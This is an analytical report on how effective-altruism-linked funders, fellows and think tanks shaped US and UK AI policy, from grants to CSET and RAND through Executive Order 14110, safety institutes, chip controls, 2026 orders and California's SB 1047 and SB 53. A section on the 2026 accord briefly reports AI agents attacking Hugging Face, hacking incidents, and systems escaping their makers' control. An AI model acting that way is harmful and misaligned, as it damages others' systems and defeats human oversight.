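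Raji and other critics objected even more to the subject matter. They thought talk of extinction would distract Congress from biased systems, misinformation and threats to privacy. The Trump administration later took up this complaint about "doom" for its own reasons, as Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

### Work on a bill, or a desk in the office

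In November 2025, the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, published the next major report on Horizon, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. It counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It focused on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support.

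Its main example was Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. While hosting a Horizon fellow, Banks's office had drafted letters with Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's dealings with China. The newspaper asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill and got no reply. The Senate added the measure to its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version.

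The cases that Politico and the Examiner describe vary in how much they show about a fellow's part in a particular policy:

| Host | Fellow's known work | Related policy | Evidence that the fellow worked on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce Committee | Mostly policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act | An existing law with provisions on AI research | An aide's statement |
| House Foreign Affairs Committee | "Supporting export controls" | Chip exports | Horizon's profile of the fellow, without a named bill |
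| Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls | Research on whether the controls reduce AI and biological risks | Chip exports | Horizon's profile of the fellow, without a named rule |
| Senator Young | Mainly support for his seat on a biotechnology commission | Biotechnology | A spokesperson's statement |
| Senator Blumenthal | Not disclosed | AI licensing | None; the office would not say |
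| Senator Banks | Not disclosed | GAIN AI Act | None; the office did not reply |

No case in the table connects a fellow to a specific clause. The two export-control profiles come closest to showing work on a policy that the donors would favour, but the hosts may have wanted that work done anyway, since the House committee oversees export controls and the bureau administers them. Horizon also has reason to overstate its fellows' importance in the profiles it uses to advertise them, while a senator's staff has reason to play it down because they will want to say that the senator decides.

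Fellows do not necessarily share their donors' views. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of both effective altruism and export controls, and some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, has taken Horizon fellows.

Still, some Horizon fellows have probably done serious legislative work, because fellows in similar programmes have. Lars Erik Schonander, a TechCongress fellow on the Senate Small Business Committee, told Roll Call that he helped to write proposals for renewing a multibillion-dollar research programme. Named accounts like his, checked against drafts and emails, would show whether Horizon fellows have done similar work, but the Examiner's example includes no such account.

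### The larger grants to think tanks

The movement's donors spend only a small part of their policy money on fellows' salaries. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic handbook chapter by Campos and Schiff, reports that by 2023 Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to reduce extreme risks from AI. Much of that paid for technical research, but the largest policy grants went to CSET, Matheny's former think tank.

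Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records that the founding $55 million covered five years from January 2019. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists a further $38.92 million over three years. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, pays for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. These awards to CSET total $101.9 million, about $5 million more than Politico reported and equivalent to nearly a third of the $330 million.

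Open Philanthropy began giving to RAND after Matheny took charge there. The first gift, in April 2023, was $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, which he used for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy explained that it had been impressed by his earlier work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. Politico reported another $10 million for biosecurity that May. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a further $10.5 million in October 2023, and its *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* records $2.5 million more in April 2024.

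Open Philanthropy gave RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center $6 million sometime after July 2024, according to the funder's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. In 2025 it gave another $2.5 million for training and research, and Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), which copies the funder's database, lists a $10 million grant in September for testing AI models.

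Tax filings suggest this list is incomplete. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* finds nine grants from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024, worth $39.3 million, while the gifts above total at most $34.5 million for those years. Adding the 2025 gifts to the tax figure brings RAND's total to at least $52 million.

| Organisation | Grants counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 to August 2021 | $101.9 million |
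| RAND | April 2023 to September 2025 | At least $52 million |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | January 2017 and September 2019 | At least $35.5 million |
| Horizon | 2022 and 2023 | At least $14.7 million |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | December 2021 only | At least $2.5 million |

The Johns Hopkins centre is the main biosecurity think tank among these grantees. GovAI has received other grants since 2021. It also runs fellowships, but its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes supervised research projects rather than jobs in government. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a younger and smaller think tank, has also received money from Open Philanthropy.

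How much influence a grant buys depends on the recipient. In 2023 CSET got almost all its income from Open Philanthropy and would hardly have existed without it. RAND, a large, old institution funded mainly by government contracts, could have survived without any of these gifts, though probably with far less work on AI. Both told Politico that donors do not control their conclusions. That may well be true, but a funder can choose to support people whose conclusions it expects to like, and Open Philanthropy cited Matheny's record as its reason for the gift to RAND.

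The evidence of attempted influence is stronger for think-tank staff than for any Horizon fellow. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Politico called a well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed plan for AI licensing to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final. That September, after Alstott testified on AI and biological weapons, Senator Mitt Romney said the evidence had made him more afraid of the technology.

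This written proposal has a date, an author and known readers, and a senator said that testimony had affected him, but Congress did not adopt licensing. Matheny claimed more success with the White House, telling colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed an executive order then in preparation.

### Comparison with industry lobbying

AI companies spent very little on lobbying when these gifts began. For 2023, OpenAI disclosed $260,000 in federal lobbying spending and Anthropic disclosed $280,000. That year RAND and Horizon together received about $37.8 million from Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropy, some 70 times the two companies' combined lobbying spending and nearly double the $19.3 million that Meta spent on lobbying.

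By 2025, company lobbying had grown much faster than the largest philanthropic gifts. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million on lobbying that year, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. The total of $48.5 million was nearly four times the $12.5 million in gifts to RAND that year, though counting other grants would narrow the gap.

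Neither comparison is exact. Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, competition and children's safety, so only part of their spending concerns AI. Lobbying figures leave out advertising, companies' own gifts to think tanks, and campaign money such as the $50 million that the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports. Most of the philanthropic money paid for research rather than lobbying, and US tax law forbids private foundations to earmark grants for lobbying. Anthropic's lobbying counts here as industry spending, although many of the movement's opponents consider the company part of the movement.

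Lobbying money pays someone to ask for a particular vote, while think-tank grants and fellowships help determine who is available when a senator's aide needs an AI bill explained. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that congressional staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given no other direction. An outside expert can have a lot of influence over staff in that position.

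Congress used to fund this kind of help itself through its Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years before Republicans closed it in the 1990s. In its final years the office cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. CSET's grants averaged about $18 million a year over the period they covered. One philanthropic couple was therefore giving a single think tank a large fraction of what Congress used to spend on its own technology advice. Congress could end that dependence at any time by paying for the advice itself.

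### Whether fellowships change careers

The most favourable assessment of Horizon comes from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on where to give. Its *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow had found a placement and that all who finished had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon had placed just over 50 people at the time. Founders Pledge recommended Horizon to donors as one of the best giving opportunities in the field.

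The evaluation relied on interviews with several current and former fellows and with other people in US policy. All the fellows interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. They may be right, but the pay and useful network they received made them likely to say so, and they cannot know what they would have done without the fellowship. Founders Pledge said it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

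Horizon's 100% figure has also fallen. By January 2026 it claimed only that a large majority of alumni stayed in policy, and the call for the 2027 cohort put the share at over 90%. That is still higher than at TechCongress, where about two-thirds of graduates move into public service and non-profits, but the two groups were different before they started. TechCongress recruits many people from technology companies, while Horizon selects people who want a career in policy. Horizon also counts a job at a think tank as success.

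A better comparison group would be the applicants Horizon nearly accepted. They wanted the same career and did about as well on the same work test, so their later jobs would be a fair guide to what the fellows would have done without the fellowship. For an even better comparison, Horizon could choose at random among the candidates it finds hardest to tell apart.

Suppose 90% of a hypothetical cohort of 35 fellows stay in policy. If 60% of 35 applicants who narrowly missed selection also end up in policy, the fellowship has added about ten people to the field. If 85% of them do, it has added about two. Horizon's advertised success rate would be the same in both cases. At the 2027 rates, a year's pay and stipends for 35 ordinary fellows cost at least $5.25 million, so each additional career would cost about $500,000 in the first case and $3 million in the second.

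One cohort would also be too small to distinguish a modest effect from no effect. With 35 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on a 5-point difference is about 15 points either way. Horizon would need to combine several years of applicants, which it could probably do by 2026.

Even a good study of fellows' careers would leave out what the host office might have done otherwise, such as take a fellow from TechCongress. Campos and Schiff raise the same question of replacement about research grants.

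Their chapter is a useful outside view, though not wholly detached, since Campos founded SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on the same risks. They argue that when donors cannot measure a fall in risk, they judge grants by indirect signs, chosen according to what they already believe about AI. An environmental charity, by contrast, can at least measure carbon emissions or river quality.

Campos and Schiff discuss the $30 million grant to OpenAI at greater length than any other example. The sum, date and recipient are public, but members of the movement still disagree about whether the grant did good or harm. Some people in the field think it sped up a dangerous race. Others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have drawn some attention to safety.

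## Executive orders and government institutes: drafting histories and survival

In October 2023, Matheny claimed that RAND's analyses had informed an executive order then being prepared. This was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed at the end of that month. Within days, Britain and the United States had announced institutes to test advanced AI models. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted exports of AI chips to China. People with EA ties worked on all of these measures. None of them needed a new statute, so the next government could undo them without legislative approval.

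### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Most of the order's provisions on catastrophic risk are in section 4, which required the Commerce Department to make companies report when they trained, or planned to train, a very large model. Companies had to describe the training, the results of safety tests, and how they protected the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. The authority for this came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents demand information from industry.

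The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, but real clusters run well below full speed and would take about a month. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

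The department began collecting information under the order in early 2024. That September it proposed a rule for quarterly reports, which it never finished.

### RAND's part in the drafting

In April 2023, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott sent a licensing plan to congressional staff. He testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, six weeks before Biden signed the order. A year later Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that the order captured all six recommendations in Alstott's testimony (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz also cited a December 2023 Politico investigation, which reported that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked mainly on section 4.

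Alstott and Matheny knew the people they were writing for. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, quoting Politico, reports that they had worked together at the White House science office and the National Security Council before joining RAND.

RAND described its role more modestly. Its spokesman Jeffrey Hiday answered that it does research on important topics and then shares it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). In Cruz's letter, a spokesperson describes the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements can all be true if Alstott's team wrote the drafts and Matheny was not involved.

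Other people were making similar proposals, which weakens the match with Alstott's testimony as evidence of RAND's influence. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models for security risks. The same month a paper on frontier AI regulation by Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold. That number was public before Alstott testified, so the match does not show that it came from RAND. It does point towards people with EA ties, though the paper's co-authors also included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

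*The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* gives most of the credit for the order to Bruce Reed, whom Biden and his chief of staff had put in charge of AI strategy. In the spring of 2023 Reed invited in Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist best known for criticizing social media. This account is compatible with the reports about RAND, whose documented contribution was to one section. It explains why the White House wanted a sweeping order, which also covered workers, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI.

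RAND staff most likely supplied early text for parts of section 4, which officials then revised. How much they revised is unknown, because neither the White House nor RAND has published the drafts. The known grants don't help to settle the question, because none was for work on the order. Open Philanthropy made one of its gifts to RAND in the month of the signing, but Matheny divided it among a training programme, a graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund.

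### Cruz's complaint and the revocation

Cruz accused the Biden administration of using the order to control what Americans could read. He said RAND had helped draft it while closely tied to the large AI companies that would benefit. His letter wrongly claimed that the order let officials monitor every company even considering an AI model, though the reporting duty began at 10^26 operations. It also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, when its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. But he was right to ask for a detailed account of RAND's role and the name of everyone there who had worked on the order.

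He also quoted an April 2024 RAND paper that warned that a new president could overturn the order and advised Congress to consider something more permanent. Congress passed no such measure. Republicans promised in their platform that summer to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it hours after he returned to the White House in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). No federal requirement to report training runs has replaced it, although the 10^26 figure later reappeared in state law.

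### The British institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, and put Ian Hogarth in charge that June. It was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Its advisory board included Christiano, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. ARC Evals, a testing group that began inside Christiano's research centre, was among the taskforce's first partners. The taskforce therefore had links from the start to both people with EA ties and the intelligence services.

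Sunak had his own reasons to act. ChatGPT had made AI a public concern, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had visited Downing Street in May, and he wanted Britain to lead in an area where no larger country yet did. He held a summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak also made the taskforce a permanent AI Safety Institute, which has mattered more than the declaration.

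Labour kept the institute after it won the 2024 election. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security rather than bias and freedom of speech. That suited researchers who cared most about catastrophic risk. Labour had promised binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models, but the institute still has no statutory power to demand access to a model.

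### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI and CAISSI

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London during the week of the Bletchley summit. Biden's order had told NIST to write guidelines for testing AI, and the Commerce Department set up the institute inside NIST to do that work. Nover reported in *Biden preaches AI safety* that a consortium of some 200 interested parties would support it. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* tied Christiano's upcoming appointment to RAND's work on the order. But NIST specializes in measurement and technical standards, so a government that wanted AI models tested would probably have thought of NIST without prompting from RAND.

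OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the institute access to new models. Those agreements did not depend on Biden's order and stayed in place after the second Trump administration revoked it. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), removing the word "safety", and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to give it access too, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

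But official support was uneven. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reported that the announcement of the new testing agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a month. By November the centre had taken its current "super intelligence" name (CAISSI), and the Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

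| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $80 million, from the Associated Press ratio | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | A small team that has lost people |
| Basis in law | Ministers' decision | Commerce Department's decision |
| Access to models before release | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies |
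| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Test reports | Publishes many of them | Stopped publishing by August 2026 |

Some members of Congress wanted to make the American centre harder to abolish. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. OpenAI asked for more, including a requirement that the centre test companies' most powerful models before release. The Decoder pointed out that this would suit a large, rich company better than its smaller rivals.

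### Chip controls and the case for them

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Saif Khan of CSET and Carrick Flynn, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, had recommended similar controls in a 2020 paper. They argued that the United States and its allies should restrict chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. Khan then joined the National Security Council staff, where Chhabra was already in charge of technology.

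Buchanan, whom Semafor called "one of the key architects" of the chip limits, followed a similar route. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses documents released under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny hired him from CSET on a loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The documents also show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary every month, so taxpayers were paying him. The Examiner nonetheless presents the arrangement as a possible conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's money. Buchanan said he followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

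The influence is easier to trace for the controls than for Biden's order, because the people who argued for the controls went on to work in the White House. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) holds them responsible for more than the controls, arguing that think tanks funded by the movement used their access to present AI as a new arms race.

The United States had plenty of other reasons for the policy. During Trump's first term, officials cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American tools and pressed the Netherlands to withhold its most advanced chipmaking machines. In 2021 a national commission on AI recommended tighter limits on such equipment. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Matheny was one of its 15 members. The Commerce Department justified the 2022 rule by citing China's use of advanced computing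 for weapons and surveillance. None of this requires a belief that AI might wipe out humanity, and some effective altruists worry that a race with China makes a catastrophe more likely.

CSET's research probably had more effect on the design of the controls than on the decision to impose them. Its analysts knew which machines China could not replace, and few people in government did. Both parties wanted to hold China back before CSET existed.

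Biden extended the limits to most of the world in January 2025 with the "AI diffusion" rule, which Trump rescinded that May before companies had to comply. Trump loosened the controls on China but did not end them, though the Examiner's statement that he rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports" could suggest that he did. In the summer of 2025 he allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. That December he approved sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue, but kept Nvidia's newest chips off limits.

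### The pre-release review of 2026

Trump's order on advanced AI came less than 18 months after he revoked Biden's. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because it was so capable at hacking. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, an early draft of which would have made government review compulsory. In May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on television that models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Encode, an advocacy group, quoted the remark in its response.

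A later draft made the compulsory review voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with a model. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that some people in the industry wanted 14 days. Trump called off a signing ceremony in late May when some of the invited executives were already travelling to it. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had left his White House post two months before, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had lobbied against the order. Advisers and cabinet members met on 1 June, and Trump signed the order the next day. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) found the signed text nearly identical to the draft. BGR identified two notable changes, a cut from 90 days to 30 and a new requirement to consult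 the commerce secretary.

Under the signed order, the National Security Agency (NSA) runs a classified test of models' hacking ability. A model that scores high enough is a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, which federal agencies help choose. Nothing in the order may be read as creating a compulsory licence. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) adds that binding rules would have to come from Congress.

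Lawyers and commentators disagreed about how voluntary this was. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it voluntary in form but noted that a later government could use the system it sets up to impose stricter requirements. The blogger Alberto, in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, argued that it would work much like a mandate, because a company that declined would look as if it had something to hide. He may be right about the largest companies, which sell to the government and to cautious businesses, but a small developer with no such customers has less to lose by refusing.

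Outsiders have had little chance to judge the framework. Agencies had until 1 August to design it, and the White House discussed it with the leading companies that week. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller labs had complained about the secrecy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

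### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its main commitments as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them. Trump called it "tremendous self-policing".

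Nobody can enforce the accord. Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed the same day, doesn't change that, since it mainly tells agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) found that the order places no obligations on companies and sets no penalties. The firm did think the accord might matter in law, because voluntary commitments can come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court hearing a negligence claim might then measure a developer against them.

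The companies met officials again on 3 December and accepted some deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for the board committees is less firm, as companies "will aim" to have them meet by the end of January. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' commitments.

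### Why the administration changed course

Trump's order differs from what effective altruists had been asking for, which suggests that they did not drive the change. They had spent years warning about engineered pathogens and AI systems that escape human control, and Alstott's 2023 plan had called for licences. The order sets out a test of hacking ability, puts an intelligence agency in charge of it and forbids licences. Its official justification is equally narrow. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) describes models that find unknown software flaws and attack them with little human help.

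Mythos also explains the timing better than any campaign does. Advocates had been making their case since long before April 2026, and the administration had resisted it. Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* also names more capable models as the catalyst. Not all the advocates supported the resulting order. According to the blogger Zvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns of losing control of AI, thought this particular scheme was likely worse than nothing. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, agreed.

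Incidents probably mattered more for the accord. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed several hacking incidents of its own. The Associated Press says that Trump acted after alarming reports of systems escaping their makers' control. It also says that his policy changes came after the resignation of a little-known Anthropic engineer who had warned about the dangers of AI. The engineer's warning may have helped, but by then the public already knew about real break-ins.

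Anthropic's role is the hardest to assess. Alberto argues that the company used its Mythos model to lobby for oversight that resembles its own practices and would burden its rivals. Gold confirms that Anthropic worked with the White House on the June order, as other large developers did. Anyone who counts Anthropic as part of the movement will see a good deal of EA influence here. But the model's abilities were real, and Anthropic did not control the administration. Under a national security memorandum issued the same month, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly break its policy that suppliers must not be able to restrict military systems. Zvi, in *Three Labs With a Plan and A Memorandum*, read it as an attempt to shut Anthropic out permanently.

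Effective altruism probably influenced the 2026 measures indirectly. It had helped fund the field of model testing, so when officials became frightened of hacking, they had a method ready to use and a small office that had practised it. That fear determined when they used the method and how far they went.

### What a new government could cancel

The measures lasted for very different lengths of time, and their legal form explains only part of the difference.

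| Measure | What it rested on | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty above 10^26 FLOP | President's order, using the Defense Production Act | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| UK institute | Ministers' decision | Survived a change of party |
| US institute | Commerce Department's decision | Survived under new names, with less independence |
| 2022 chip controls | Department's rule, under a 2018 export law | Survived, with exceptions for some chips |
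| AI diffusion rule | The same export law | Rescinded in May 2025 |
| Pre-release review | President's order | Voluntary; the next president can revoke it |
| White House Accord | Signatures | First deadlines not yet reached |

Trump could end the reporting duty in a day because the Defense Production Act allows a president to demand such reports but does not require it. The export law likewise permits limits on chips without requiring the ones Biden chose, yet the 2022 controls outlasted the executive order Biden issued a year later. Many Republicans wanted to restrain China, while their party had campaigned against the order. Britain's institute also had support in both main parties, and it gave ministers technical advice they could not easily get elsewhere.

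Both institutes survived, but they dropped "safety" from their names, and the American one lost staff and independence. Its testing agreements lasted because they required little of the companies and the new administration gave up nothing by keeping them. The reporting requirement, the only 2023 measure that compelled companies to do anything, was the first to end.

Obernolte's bill would fix part of this weakness. A future president could still leave the centre short of money or appoint a director who did nothing, but abolishing it would take another act of Congress.

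## American laws on frontier AI: from draft to signature

Congress has never required AI companies to guard against a catastrophe, so the laws that bind frontier developers come from the states. California's legislature passed a strong bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a weaker one in 2025. New York and Illinois later passed their own frontier AI laws. Groups with ties to effective altruism sponsored both California bills, and industry opponents won changes to both.

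### SB 1047 and its sponsors

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose it and lobby for it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, now called Encode.

The action fund had the clearest tie to effective altruism. Its parent, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research non-profit, had received more than $9 million from Open Philanthropy and $6.5 million from the FTX Future Fund. Encode began in 2020 as a youth campaign against the use of algorithms in bail decisions. Economic Security California Action works on family incomes and corporate power and has no known tie to the movement.

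Some critics nonetheless treated the bill as the movement's own. *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, attacked an early version that would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government. It predicted that "E.A.-influenced AI doomers" would staff the division and block research they disliked. The bill that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), had no such division. It provided for a nine-member board, including one seat each for an AI safety expert, the AI industry and the open-source community, and developers would not have needed the board's permission to train a model.

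Reason made a stronger case about a federal proposal from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. The plan would have required companies to get permits and allowed a single administrator to shut down the whole frontier industry for six months. It had no sponsor in Congress when Reason described it. SB 1047 was much milder than what some safety advocates wanted.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker. They argued that the federal government should set AI safety rules and that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for how other people used them. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Anthropic first asked for changes. Wiener made many of them in August, and Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely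 outweighed its costs. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models because they were large and expensive, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict rules even to basic uses, without considering whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Earlier that month he had said publicly that he worried the bill could have a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers.

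### The expert report and the second bill

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to work out a policy. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment. None of the three is known as an effective altruist. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended publishing companies' safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, reporting serious incidents and having outsiders carry out checks.

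Wiener had already introduced SB 53, which then covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report's emphasis on transparency may have encouraged him to expand the bill. Within weeks, he added provisions on safety plans and incident reports.

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the new bill too, but the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's action fund as a sponsor. The project has a stronger tie to the movement than the fund does. Its co-founder Nick Beckstead, Ord's co-author in 2014, worked at Open Philanthropy and ran the FTX Future Fund.

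Wiener narrowed SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the changes he made to meet opponents' concerns. He removed the requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He also raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and added confidentiality for companies' assessments of models used internally.

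An earlier analysis by the same Assembly committee defined a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 100 people, and the final law made the definition stricter by lowering the number to 50.

By September a large coalition of unions, civil society groups and AI safety groups supported the bill, along with Anthropic. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, still opposed it. Three other business associations said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further, though the committee noted that some groups' positions might not reflect the latest text. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

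### What survived

The comparison below uses the bill that Newsom vetoed and the law he signed, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, plus some costly modified versions | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Survived |
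| Companies covered | Any developer of such a model | Full duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Weakened |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks and crimes | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Survived, with a higher damage figure |
| Safety plan | Written before training, to meet a duty of reasonable care | Published framework describing how the company handles the risks; the company must follow it | Weakened |
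| Unsafe release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban | Dropped |
| Audits | Every year from 2026, by an outsider | None; the company describes how it uses outside assessors | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to switch off training and every copy it controlled | No requirement | Dropped |
| Cloud providers | Had to identify customers buying enough computing power for a covered model | No requirement | Dropped |
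| Liability | Attorney general could seek damages, including punitive damages | Attorney general can seek only the civil penalty; other liability law still applies | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some incidents that only raised the risk | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Weakened |
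| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
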